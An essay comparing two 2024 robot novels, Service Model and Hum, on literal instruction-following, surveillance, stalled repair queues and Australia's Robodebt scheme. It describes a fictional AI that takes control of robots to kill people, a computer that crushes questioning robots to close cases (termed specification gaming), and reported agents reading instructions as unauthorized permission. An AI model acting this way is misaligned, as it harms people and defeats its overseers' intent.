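# Servile robots and automated labor in Adrian Tchaikovsky's Service Model and Helen Phillips's Hum

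## The two novels and the machines they imagine

*Service Model*, by the British writer Adrian Tchaikovsky, and *Hum*, by the American writer Helen Phillips, are science fiction novels that came out nine weeks apart in the summer of 2024. Both are set in a future where machines do much of the work people once did for a living. Tchaikovsky's book is a comedy about a robot valet who wanders through the ruins of civilization looking for someone to serve. Phillips's is an anxious, intimate book about a family short of money in a hot and heavily watched city. The robots in both mostly follow instructions, and much of the interest lies in working out who gave those instructions, whether the result helps anyone, and how much the robot understands.

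Tchaikovsky studied zoology and psychology and practiced law in Leeds. Tordotcom published *Service Model* in the United States on June 4, 2024, and Tor published the British edition two days later, according to Pan Macmillan's page for the book. Phillips grew up in Colorado and teaches at Brooklyn College. *Hum* is the latest of her six books. Marysue Rucci Books published it in the United States on August 6, 2024, according to Kirkus Reviews, and Atlantic Books' page for the novel lists the British edition for November.

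### The two plots

In *Service Model*, Charles is a robot valet to an elderly man in a manor. One morning he kills his master without knowing why, and the household removes him from its roster, so he becomes Uncharles. He reports for repair to a diagnostics center that can no longer repair anything. There he meets the Wonk, who believes Uncharles has acquired free will and becomes his companion. Uncharles only wants another human to serve. He tries the Farm, where conscripts act out twenty-first-century life, and then a Library whose robot librarians are making human knowledge unreadable as they preserve it. A voice called God finds him more posts, the last under a robot king in a war without people. God turns out to be the program that ran the justice system, and it has been taking control of robots to kill humans, including Charles's master. It orders Uncharles to kill the Wonk. He refuses,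 and the two of them free other robots from its control and try to start a new society with the surviving people.

In *Hum*, May Webb has lost her job to artificial intelligence. In exchange for ten months' salary, she lets a humanoid robot called a hum alter her face so that surveillance cameras cannot recognize it. She spends much of the money on three nights in the Botanical Garden, a walled refuge in the middle of the city, with her husband Jem and their children Lu and Sy. She makes everyone leave their devices at home, including the children's bunnies, wrist-worn devices that report their location and vital signs. Then the children go missing. May now badly wants the surveillance that her altered face lets her escape, and she has to trust a hum whose motives she cannot work out. A video turns the public against her. Hums gather recordings and other data on the family and judge her fitness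 as a mother, and one of them comes into the Webbs' apartment.

In a Q&A on Simon & Schuster's *Hum* page, Phillips says she rewrote the ending many times so that several readings would stay plausible.

### Tchaikovsky's valet and the paper napkins

*Service Model* grew out of a joke by Douglas Adams. Tchaikovsky retold it to Sylvia Bishop in August 2026 in *Dystopian Sci Fi Books*, an interview for the recommendation site Five Books. The joke comes from *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, the second of Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide* novels. Zaphod Beeblebrox finds an intact starship on a world where civilization has collapsed. Its passengers lie in suspended animation while the ship waits for a consignment of lemon-soaked paper napkins before taking off. Zaphod points out that there is no society left to make napkins. The ship calmly replies that a new civilization will arise at some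 point and will most likely invent lemon-soaked paper napkins, and that the flight can leave then.

The ship's reasoning is surprisingly sound if its rule has no exceptions. The ship must not leave without napkins, and there are none, but given enough time somebody will probably make some, so the ship should wait. The mistake is to treat the rule as having no exceptions. Somebody presumably wrote it to make the passengers a little more comfortable, and any passenger who woke up and heard the facts would rather fly without a napkin than lie in storage until the next civilization makes some. The ship was given the rule but not the reason for it, and the people who could have waived it are dead. Tchaikovsky describes this attitude as "100% logic, 100% nonsense". It is also called literal instruction-following, which means doing what an instruction says when this no longer serves what the person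 giving it wanted.

With Uncharles, Tchaikovsky tries to spend a whole novel inside a mind of that sort. Uncharles follows directives, which he works through in a task queue, an ordered list of jobs (Tchaikovsky also calls it a directives queue). He is a human-facing robot, the novel's term for one built to deal with people, with manners and speech to match, and his directives are sophisticated enough to leave him a lot of room to improvise. He can draw up a long plan of his own, provided it ends with him having an owner again and being able to do his job. But he won't think of anything that doesn't serve the queue, even his own survival. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that at several points in the book it would be perfectly logical for Uncharles to let himself be destroyed, because nothing in the queue gives him a reason to object.

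Tchaikovsky has written at length from the point of view of spiders, and he wanted to avoid writing either spiders or robots as people in costume. In his view, most fictional robots are people in every respect except how other people treat them, and he traces this kind of robot back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*). The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labor. Its robots are artificial workers of synthetic flesh who take over the world's work and then rise up and wipe out almost all of humanity.

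The novel doesn't settle whether Uncharles really is so different. He insists throughout that he has no feelings and doesn't truly think. Tchaikovsky says that more may be going on inside him than he would admit, and that even at the end it is unclear how far he is thinking and how far he is following a complicated chain of logic. Andrew M. Butler, who chairs the judges of the Arthur C. Clarke Award, leaned toward the second reading when he talked to Bishop (2025), in *The Best Science Fiction Books of 2025*. He doubted that Uncharles was a rebel at all, since the robot is "just obeying its programming", and compared him to the Good Soldier Švejk, the hero of Jaroslav Hašek's Czech novel, who keeps getting into trouble by following orders. Butler then remembered the dead master and partly withdrew the claim, though he didn't need to, because God was responsible for the killing. Uncharles's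 refusal to kill the Wonk is much harder to reconcile with Butler's reading.

### Phillips's hums

*Hum* began with an advertisement for dishcloths. Phillips was walking home from work one evening when she thought that she needed new ones, and when she opened her computer, it showed her the ad. She found this eerie but bought the dishcloths anyway. She told Jane Ciabattari in *Helen Phillips on Writing Speculative Fiction in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the novel takes that kind of surveillance to its logical extreme.

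Phillips started work on *Hum* in earnest in the fall of 2019, with about a hundred pages of loose notes and a long reading list. By March 2020 she had written about fifty pages, but the pandemic then stopped her for three months while she moved her classes online and oversaw her children's schooling. She kept in touch with the project by reading for a few minutes at the end of the day. She read Clifford Pickover's illustrated history of artificial intelligence, Sherry Turkle's *Reclaiming Conversation*, on how digital devices affect conversation, and Franklin Foer's *World Without Mind*, an attack on the big technology companies. David Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth*, particularly its chapter on air quality, shaped the novel's climate.

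The premise of *Hum* predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, though a reader who picks up the novel now could easily take it for a response to the chatbot. Phillips told Arturo Vidich (2024), in *Helen Phillips Isn’t Afraid of the Algorithm*, that her reading had suggested something like ChatGPT was coming. But she kept writing long after March 2020, and it is hard to know how much of the hums' conversation she had written before the chatbots arrived.

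Phillips also interviewed Arthur Miller (not the playwright), who wrote *The Artist in the Machine* and gave her a hopeful view of creative work that humans and AI do together. She spoke with Kenneth Gould, a Brooklyn College colleague who studies climate change and sociology, and with her friend Kendyl Salcito about capitalism and international development work. Phillips told Vidich that one idea kept coming up, that community is what gets people through. She worried the idea was almost saccharine, but she tried to build it into the end of the book.

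*Hum* has endnotes, which is unusual for a novel, and they give real sources for the snatches of news that run through the story. In *Hum by Helen Phillips*, a review for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Ian Mond recognized several of these items: the disappearance of birds in America, the rise in microplastics, and the time Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The notes also quote a *New Yorker* article by John Seabrook about Adam Harvey, who had designed makeup to defeat face detection and gave it up. Any pattern that fooled a system could be added to its training data, so each attempt to hide might make the system better at finding faces. Mond thinks the sourcing sets the book apart from most dystopias, whose worlds a reader can dismiss as imaginary. That seems right about the news items and the gadgets, but the argument is weaker for the hums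 themselves, since sources for past events can't show that robots like these are coming.

The hums are slim figures of polished plastic and brushed aluminum, so elegant that May mistakes the first one she sees, at a bus stop, for a sculpture. A year later they are everywhere. They dispense medicine at the pharmacy, take blood pressure, patrol the streets beside human police officers, drive cars for hire, deliver parcels and do dentistry. They are networked with one another and talk fluently and politely. The demand for them comes from government institutions and private companies rather than households, so a family like the Webbs meets them mostly across a counter or from the back seat of a car, and it is more serious when one enters the apartment. At home people have other machines, such as the woom, a padded private pod where one person can stream, browse and talk to software.

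Uncharles has a queue and wants a master, while a hum has several masters at once, and the person in front of it may not be the main one. A hum helps customers but also advertises to them unless they pay to stop the ads. Phillips told Ciabattari that she liked the name because it can suggest either the low, nagging noise of machinery or a parent humming to a child. It also sounds to her like the sacred syllable *om*. She calls the hums instruments of capitalism, advertising and surveillance, but also says they have help and wisdom to offer.

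### Fiction's AI and language models

Tchaikovsky doesn't want the machines in novels confused with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write fluent replies to people's prompts. In the August 2026 interview, he recommended Ray Nayler's *The Mountain in the Sea*, a novel with an AI in it. He complained that science fiction writers now always have to specify that they mean "actual AI" and not a large language model, which he dismissed as "spicy-autocorrect nonsense".

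The jibe was well out of date as a description of what language models could do by that summer, but it does help explain Tchaikovsky's own novel. Uncharles reasons from explicit directives, and he usually goes wrong by following a rule that no longer has a purpose. He is closer to an older idea of the computer than to a program that has learned its habits from human writing.

The hums are closer to existing technology. Mond assumes that they run on the language models May once helped to improve, and he calls them "slightly more advanced than ChatGPT". That may be true of their conversation, but it understates their other abilities, because a hum also operates on May's face, and Phillips told Vidich that she imagined "super intelligent, embodied robots" that do not exist yet.

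### Literary models and awards

The five parts of *Service Model* have titles that look like robot serial numbers: KR15-T, K4FK-R, 4W-L, 80RH-5 and D4NT-A. Readers on the novel's Goodreads page decoded them as Christie, Kafka, Orwell, Borges and Dante. Each part borrows from its author. The death at the manor gets an Agatha Christie investigation, the repair center has the endless procedure of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, and the Farm draws on George Orwell. The Library recalls Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", a story about a library that holds every possible book, and the journey to God follows Dante. Some Goodreads readers found that this made the second half episodic. In Strange Horizons, Gautam Bhatia also finds echoes of older science fiction, above all Isaac Asimov's 1941 robot story "Liar!"

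*Service Model* reached three major shortlists in 2025 and won none of them. The Hugo Awards' *2025 Hugo Awards* (2025) page lists it among the six finalists for Best Novel, along with Tchaikovsky's *Alien Clay*. In the Locus Awards, which readers vote on, it came eighth among science fiction novels, four places behind *Alien Clay*, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2025* (2025). It was also one of six books on Sci-Fi-London's *Clarke Award shortlist* (2025). Tchaikovsky had won the Clarke in 2016 for *Children of Time*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Arthur C Clarke Award* entry, the 2025 award went to Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot*, about a robot companion programmed to keep one man happy.

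*Hum* won the £10,000 Climate Fiction Prize in May 2026, the prize's second year. The jury included the climate scientist Friederike Otto. Although the novel is named after its robots, heat and bad air are on almost every page, and May is homesick for a forest that has burned down. The year before, Brooklyn Public Library (2025) had named *Hum* one of three books on the fiction shortlist for its book prize, which Emet North won with *In Universes*.

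## The manor: a valet's task list and the death of his master

Charles is valet to a man who no longer does anything and has not left the manor for 2,230 days, a little over six years. In the opening chapter of Service Model, Tchaikovsky describes one morning of Charles's work, task by task, before any of the robots notices that the master is dead. Nearly every task has a reason, usually something the master once said, but almost none does him any good.

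### The morning's tasks

On activation, Charles checks his master's travel arrangements. He already knows there are none, because he checked the night before as his last task. The morning check dates from two years earlier, when the master forgot he had already given standing instructions about travel and told Charles to check first thing every day.

Charles then dusts the traveling suit he laid out the previous morning, hangs it in the wardrobe and lays out an identical one, with a pair of shoes that don't need polishing. He is following an order from the last time he and his master traveled. The master probably wanted fresh travel clothes only on days when he was traveling, but he phrased the order loosely, so Charles lays them out every day because his job is to obey the wording.

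Charles next asks House, the majordomo computer that runs the manor, whether the lady of the house has any special requirements, what her schedule is, and whether she has left instructions about dress that might affect what the master wears. House patiently confirms that there has been no lady of the house for seventeen years and twelve days, and Charles ticks off each item. He also asks House to send the master's schedule to the lady's maidservant. House can't find a working mailbox for the maidservant, so the message isn't delivered, but the task only required sending it.

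There is no schedule to send in any case, because Charles files one every evening and then deletes it. More than two hundred days ago, the master shouted at him that filing schedules was pointless, since the master never did anything, and that Charles might as well delete the schedule. Charles and House could both see that it would be more efficient to delete the instruction to file schedules, but neither had the authority to overrule the master, so they settled on a routine that obeys both orders. Each morning House tells Charles that no schedule is on record, which mildly disconcerts him. When he tries to report a fault, House refers him to the special instructions in his own task queue.

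Charles then wakes his master. A kitchen robot brings tea, and Charles hands over a tablet loaded with articles. The master complains about them, deletes them all and says he won't keep up his subscriptions, but he never tells Charles to cancel any, so he gets the same disappointing reading the next day. Charles helps him into his gown and slippers, shaves him, and lays out day clothes that he will probably not put on. Then Charles goes to the garage to clean the interiors of three vintage cars. In all Charles's years of service, the master has asked him five times to drive one of them.

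### Why the useless tasks continue

Charles often sees that his work is useless, so stupidity does not explain all of this. His tasks go wrong in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy.

Some of Charles's instructions are out of date, but nobody has canceled them. For example, he still sends messages to the lady's maidservant. These were presumably useful seventeen years ago, since two people dressing for the same dinner need to know each other's plans. Charles understands the instruction and carries it out correctly, but the household has changed. Somebody should review the list from time to time, or instructions should lapse unless somebody renews them.

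The traveling suit is different because the master never wanted what Charles does with it. Even on his first day back from that last trip, he had no use for a fresh traveling suit in his own house. Charles reads the instruction too literally, and acting on what the master probably meant would fix this. He is already clever enough to do that but doesn't have permission, and Tchaikovsky explains why: "Nobody wanted to be corrected by their valet." The suits are wasted because the owners paid for a deferential robot.

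Charles is just as literal about the subscriptions, but here his literalness makes him do too little. A human valet who heard his employer say he was giving up his magazines would either cancel them or ask. Charles treats the announcement as a remark because it wasn't phrased as an order. If asked, he would say that his master likes to begin the day in a bad temper, so leaving the subscriptions alone may even be right.

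Another cause of the problem with the schedule is that Charles has no authority to ask whether a task still matters. He and House understand what the master wants and know how to give it to him, but they can't propose it. Similarly, an old subroutine checks Charles's duties every day for ways to save work, and it suggests that he leave the same day clothes out for several days. No task on his list allows him to pass on a recommendation, so he stores the report with all the earlier ones, and producing these reports becomes another waste of effort.

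I think the lack of authority to ask does the most harm, because it keeps the other mistakes going.

The valet could have ended six years of laying out the suit by asking his master, over the morning tea, whether he still wanted it done. But his master dies before the morning is over, leaving nobody to answer the question.

House has some discretion. The staff used to line up every week for the master to inspect them. Charles inspected them beforehand, so thoroughly that the master never found anything wrong and eventually stopped coming. House then discontinued the inspections under a rarely used cost-saving measure. So the manor can end a pointless task, but it seems unable to end one that the master ordered in person. For some years after the inspections ended, Charles's own routine kept setting aside resources for them each week.

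OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its AI models to behave. The October 2026 version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which allows for cases where they are a poor one. A valet built on that principle would leave the traveling suit in the wardrobe, or at least ask about it. But latitude can also be dangerous, and OpenAI has reported the opposite error too, in which agents interpreted routine instructions too broadly, as permission for things nobody had authorized.

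### The red stains

Charles kills his master while shaving him, but Tchaikovsky leaves the killing out of the scene. Charles sets out the shaving kit while his master finishes the tea, and then, "After the shaving", he goes back to the wardrobe. A first-time reader has no reason to pause at those three words.

Charles finds the first sign of trouble in the garage, where the white leather he has just cleaned in the first car is streaked with red and pink. He checks that his senses are working and asks House to look through his eyes. House confirms the stains and passes on notes from the kitchen, which has received a badly discolored teacup, and the washroom, which has received yesterday's clothes in an unusual state. Charles asks whether the kitchen has switched to a tea with more tannin. Both departments have logged blood as a stain because their job is to deal with stains.

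For a moment it seems to Charles that something terrible has happened. Then he finds a subroutine for clothes that get dirty before anyone wears them, and carries on. He asks House to send a footman to apologize to the master for the delay. He lays out a fresh set of clothes and finds fainter marks in the same places. The clothes still in the wardrobe are clean when he checks them, but the next set he lays out becomes faintly red and tacky wherever he touches it. The last step of the procedure is to look at his own hands.

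This is decent troubleshooting and it leads him to the right answer, but he has been trying to solve a laundry problem, and his task list did not include checking whether his master was still alive. House asks him to return to the bedroom for a second opinion. There he consults an archive of emergency first aid and works out that the red came from inside his master.

According to the plot summary by SuperSummary, a study-guide site, Charles replays his recording of the killing and sees his hand depart from the usual shave, but he finds no motive and no trace of a decision. He can't know that God was controlling him. Macmillan's *Sneak Peek for Service Model* partly reveals this by describing a robot with "a nasty little idea downloaded into its core programming". The same blurb describes the robot as running away, which is a poor description of Charles, who tells House that he has committed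 a murder, asks for the police, and leaves only when House sends him.

Charles also worries about his job. SciFi Mind's *Service Model by Adrian Tchaikovsky* recounts his reasoning that, since the kitchen robots get another chance when they break dishes, a valet should not lose his place after killing only one master. The reviewer takes this as a sign that Charles has a sense of fairness, which robots are not supposed to have. Perhaps he does, but his argument works only if killing a man is comparable to breaking a dish, and he doesn't seem to notice the difference.

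The valet also wonders whether his master's death need affect the day's work. Munro (2024), in *SERVICE MODEL by Adrian Tchaikovsky (BOOK REVIEW)*, quotes the valet's thought that, for a man so idle, "being dead should hardly make a ripple in his schedule". The valet has some evidence for this, since he had already spent part of the morning working for a dead man, and the work went exactly as usual until the stains appeared.

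Charles can't go on like this, because two of his protocols now conflict. According to SuperSummary, one blocks every task connected with his dead master, and the other, meant for investigations, prevents him from clearing his queue. Nadya Mercki, who reviewed the novel for the British Fantasy Society, points out that ticking off tasks keeps his processors from overloading. So whatever he feels about his master, if anything, he has a practical reason to want somebody in authority to sort things out.

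It is harder to say how much Charles understands. He wonders whether he did his part in the weekly inspections too well. If he had let the occasional speck of dust through, the master might have kept coming for the suspense. This is a shrewd thought about a bored man, but Tchaikovsky immediately assures the reader that Charles has no opinion on the subject. The blog SelfAwarePatterns observes that the novel often mentions mental states that nobody would design a valet to feel, and that these remarks could be either Charles's reflections on himself or the narrator's comments. In either case, the thought about the dust seems to require some grasp of other people's motives.

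An engineer who had not read the book commented under that review that no competent company would build such a robot. Its designers would try to anticipate everything that could go wrong, measure the quality of each shave, and make the worst mistakes physically impossible. The objection is hard to answer when it comes to shaving, since a safety razor would probably have saved the master's life. It has less force against the household routine. The manor already generates feedback in a daily efficiency report, but no one reads it.

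### Inspector Birdbot's inquiry

The police are also robots, and they are slow to arrive because they have many calls to answer and trouble with maintenance. The detective, Inspector Birdbot, has a torn rubber face. The medical robot responsible for determining the cause of death is called Doctor Namehere, which looks like a placeholder that nobody replaced.

Birdbot conducts a full investigation even though the culprit has reported himself, confesses repeatedly, and has a recording of the act. He conducts it aloud, for the benefit of humans who aren't there. He gathers the household for a denouement, the scene near the end of many Agatha Christie novels in which the detective assembles the suspects and names the murderer. In the passage Munro quotes, the robots stare at Birdbot glassily and don't gasp because they don't breathe.

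In Christie's version of the scene, the murderer is in the room hiding their guilt, and the detective's performance may push them into giving themselves away in front of witnesses. Here, Charles is hiding nothing, and the witnesses are footmen and kitchen staff with no view on the matter. Birdbot does everything an audience would expect of a detective, but he does not find out why the master died.

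The inquiry's worst mistake is its handling of Charles's confession. According to SuperSummary, Birdbot can't accept the confession without a motive, and Charles has none to offer, so Birdbot rules the death an industrial accident. People do confess to crimes they haven't committed, and asking for a motive is one sensible way to test a confession. But the recording already shows that Charles held the razor, so his lack of a motive is no reason to doubt that part of his confession.

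Charles's lack of a motive is a reason to look further. A valet who kills for no reason, and whose records contain no decision to kill, may well have been under somebody else's control, as Charles was. This was the best clue in the case, and Birdbot used it only to choose a category. "Industrial accident" is closer to the truth than murder by Charles, since he did not choose to kill. But it also ends the investigation of a deliberate killing, while God remains free to use other robots in the same way.

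GeekDad's *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* attributes the fall of the novel's world to well-meant, logical inferences that build up to calamity, rather than to disastrous intent. That description fits Birdbot and the suits in the wardrobe well, but not the razor.

Birdbot and the doctor have the same trouble that Charles and House had with the schedule. According to SciFi Mind, the proceedings stall whenever a step needs approval from above. The humans who could give it are gone, and the central AI systems reply only that they have no power to approve anything. It is hard to see whom the inquiry serves. A May 2025 review in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn fairly observes that the robot police and doctor follow their programming faithfully while the problem remains unaddressed.

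### How the order to Charles lapsed

Birdbot orders Charles to report to Decommissioning. House, however, wants him to go to Diagnostics, and it removes him from the household roster. He has to hand back his uniform and his name, since both belong to the manor, and he becomes an Undesignated Valet Unit. On SelfAwarePatterns's account, losing the name is what releases him from Birdbot's order. The reasoning goes like this:

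1. Birdbot orders Charles to report for decommissioning.
2. House removes the valet from its roster.
3. The name "Charles" belongs to the manor, so the valet has to give it up.
4. The order applies to Charles, and no robot is now called Charles.
5. Therefore no robot has to report for decommissioning.

Nothing is wrong with the first three steps. A household can dismiss a valet, keep the livery, and keep the name if it owns it.

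The mistake is in step 4. Birdbot used the name "Charles" to pick out the robot who had just confessed to cutting a man's throat, and the order was obviously meant to stop that robot from killing again. It still applied to him after he lost the name, just as a prison sentence still applies to a murderer who changes his name. Step 4 takes "Charles" to mean whichever robot has the name at the time. On that reading, if House acquired a new valet the next day and called him Charles, the new robot would have to go and be destroyed for something he hadn't done.

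Another explanation, from SuperSummary, is that House had already ordered the valet to Diagnostics, and the earlier order takes precedence. Both explanations may be right. Precedence alone only determines where he goes first, so he could still report to Decommissioning after visiting Diagnostics. He no longer has to make that second visit because he has lost his name.

House's order is arguably the better of the two. If the death was an accident, somebody should find the fault before destroying the machine, especially if other valets of the same model are shaving other masters. But neither Birdbot nor House appears to have considered this, and as a result the robot is free to seek a new employer just after killing his last one.

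The valet still believes there is an error and that he should report it. House tells him there is no error. The valet sets off on foot for Central Services, sure that somebody there will put things right, and passes one neglected manor after another on the way.

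## Central Services: a repair queue that does not move

Uncharles arrives at Central Services expecting a diagnosis but finds a long, unmoving line of robots waiting to get in. Some seem to have been there for years.

The staff are also robots, and no humans supervise them. Mercki explains that work has stopped until a human of Grade Seven or higher issues directives to resolve a problem. No such human is there, so the robots inside and outside the building keep waiting.

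### Why nothing leaves the queue

Robots join the line because somebody has sent them. House sent Uncharles, and once he had left the grounds, his fault was no longer the manor's problem. Other households can do the same whether or not the center is repairing anything, so robots keep arriving. They can't go any further without a decision that only a senior human may make. When no human answers, the staff don't treat the silence as a refusal, which would let them send the robots home. The robots can't give up either, because they came for a diagnosis and haven't had one.

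Requiring a senior person's approval is a common safeguard, and it may have prevented some bad repairs while the center still had senior staff. But the designers seem to have left out a rule for when no senior staff are there. In human offices, a deputy usually signs instead, or the request lapses after a month and the sender has to decide whether it still matters.

Varun Mehta, a blogger who reads the novel as a study in task management, notes that some high-priority tasks have been open for more than a thousand days. Old tasks never expire, and the robots have no way to discard them. Uncharles should probably be repaired first, since he has cut someone's throat and may do it again, but marking a task as urgent doesn't help when the queue isn't moving.

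### Out of line and into data compression

Uncharles walks past the other robots. A few follow him, but most stay where they are. This looks like the first sign of a will of his own, as the Wonk will soon argue, but it also fits his instructions. He came for a diagnosis, and standing in line is only a way to get one, while the robots who stay behind treat waiting as their task.

Inside, Uncharles meets the Wonk, whom he takes for a diagnostician. Mercki describes a rather faulty robot who can communicate only by voice, can't control her intonation, and needs sustenance to recharge. These are clues that the Wonk is human, which Uncharles doesn't work out until much later. Even as a human, she doesn't have the rank to restart the repairs.

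Uncharles keeps asking when, or whether, there will be any service. The central computer decides that he is taking up too much of its processing capacity and orders his removal to "data compression", where a machine crushes robots into small cubes. The term normally refers to a harmless computing operation that stores a file in less space so that a program can restore it later.

The order makes some sense if the computer considers only its own workload. A robot that waits in silence takes almost no processing time, but one that asks questions takes more, and the center has no answer that would satisfy it. Crushing the robot ends the questions and closes its case, since a count of the robots still waiting doesn't show whether the others were repaired or crushed. AI researchers call this kind of behavior specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated measure of success while missing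 its purpose. The center apparently doesn't need a senior human's approval to destroy a robot, although it does need that approval to repair one.

The Publishers Weekly review (2024) gives a darker explanation: the world has too many robots, and its repair facilities are "scrap heaps in disguise". On this view, the center's real purpose is to crush unwanted robots, and the promise of repair gets them to walk there by themselves. That would explain why destruction is so easy to authorize, but not why robots stand in line for years, since a scrapyard with a working crusher would have no reason to keep them waiting. Perhaps the center was built for repairs and gradually turned to disposal once it had more robots than it could handle.

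Uncharles escapes through a run of unlikely events, still without a diagnosis.

### What the queue takes from Kafka

The main model for this part of *Service Model* is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a bank official named Josef K. wakes one morning to find himself under arrest and never learns the charge. The court has offices in the attics of apartment buildings, with clerks, files and procedures. Everybody follows the procedures, but nobody can tell K. what they are for. Central Services once had an obvious purpose, but a visitor could no longer tell what it was by watching what happens there.

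A painter who knows the judges tells K. that he can hope for one of three results: a real acquittal, which the painter has never seen; an apparent acquittal, after which the court may arrest him again at any time; or a case kept at an early stage indefinitely. Central Services gives roughly the third result to everyone who stays in line.

Kafka's priest also tells K. a story about a man from the country who asks a doorkeeper to admit him to the Law. The doorkeeper says that he can't come in yet, and warns of other doorkeepers further inside, each more powerful than the last. The door is open, but the man sits beside it and waits until he dies. Readers have often wondered what would have happened if he had walked in. Uncharles more or less does that, and the central computer can be read as one of the doorkeepers further inside.

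Uncharles is an unusual Josef K., though, because he has confessed and wants more attention from the authorities than they will give him, whereas K. insists that he is innocent and wants the court to leave him alone. Uncharles knows exactly what he did but doesn't know why he did it.

Central Services is also the name of the firm that controls everyone's heating ducts in Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), another comedy about deadly paperwork. Tchaikovsky may not have had the film in mind.

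Reviewers mostly read the bureaucracy as a joke about people. GeekDad describes it as a regular theme of Tchaikovsky's that also appears in *Alien Clay*. Munro finds the novel's conflicts closer to forceful bureaucracy than to the robot wars of the *Terminator* films, and traces all the trouble to human error. Mercki goes further and reads the book as a picture of humanity today, "people who have to work like robots" at senseless tasks they have invented for themselves.

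Mercki's reading suits the staff at Central Services, who behave like any clerks waiting for a signature, better than it suits the robots in line. Hungry, bored people would go home or start shouting after a day or two, and somebody would have to deal with them. The robots' patience removes that pressure, which is one reason the line can last for years.

### Would anyone build it?

The engineer who objected to the robot with the razor had a similar complaint about the repair queue, which was that a decent organization measures its own performance and corrects itself. The US Social Security Administration may take months or years over a case, but it eventually finishes it. Central Services would fail a basic audit under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management.

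This is a fair criticism of the design. Even a crude monthly report would show that no robots were coming out repaired. But a report is useful only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it, and Central Services has nobody who is able. The Australian government had plenty of people who could have changed its Robodebt scheme, and it still lasted four years.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was an automated process for recovering welfare overpayments. The government began it in 2015 and largely abandoned it in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated how the scheme came about. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's long extract from the inquiry's report, includes the inquiry's account of income averaging, the scheme's central rule.

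Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, or two-week period, but the tax office had only the total an employer reported, often for a whole year. The system compared this total with the income the person had declared and asked the person to explain any difference. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights. It then treated the average as the person's actual income and calculated a debt.

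Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She then loses her job and lives on a benefit of $500 a fortnight until the end of June, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000 that year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

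| Each fortnight from January to June | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over thirteen fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the 10 percent penalty the scheme could add. The woman owes nothing. Her employer's total and her own reports are correct, and the error comes entirely from spreading her wages over months when she had none. If she logs on and truthfully confirms that she earned $26,000 that year, the system treats this as agreement and produces the same debt.

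Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

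The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Its staff used to review about 20,000 discrepancies a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process.

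According to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, the government eventually claimed about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission gives a slightly different total of A$1.751 billion for the debts written off, and puts refunds at A$746 million, to about 381,000 people. In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News also reports that some of the people the government pursued went without food and that some died by suicide.

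### Why complaints did not stop it

The department's first warning came in 2014, before the scheme began, when it compared averaged debts with debts its staff had worked out by hand and found that just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

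People who received the letters had trouble even complaining. Human Services had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push everyone online. It asked for proof of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also didn't explain the calculation in the debt notices, so a person with a false debt couldn't easily find the error.

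Many people complained anyway. By January 2017 the newspapers were full of stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Ministers responded by defending the scheme and attacking its critics in the media.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, then looked into Robodebt, which was about as close as the scheme came to the engineer's audit. Social Services first gave him a new legal opinion in favor of averaging. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited his report against later critics.

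Some people took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. Human Services didn't appeal these rulings. It recalculated the debt in each case and went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easy to get away with because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. When a woman named Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

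This is where Robodebt most resembled data compression. In both places, the office closed the case of whoever was causing trouble, and did so sooner the more successful the complaint was, but left the procedure unchanged. The people who won against Robodebt were still much better off than a robot in a crusher.

The government abandoned the scheme only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A second Federal Court case ended that November with a declaration to the same effect. The Royal Commission later made 57 recommendations, including a clear path for people to seek review of automated decisions and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Charles lacked an effective way to report problems at the manor, where nobody read his efficiency reports.

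If no decision arrives, the diagnostics center at Central Services leaves a case open forever. Robodebt, by contrast, treated a person's silence as grounds for a debt.

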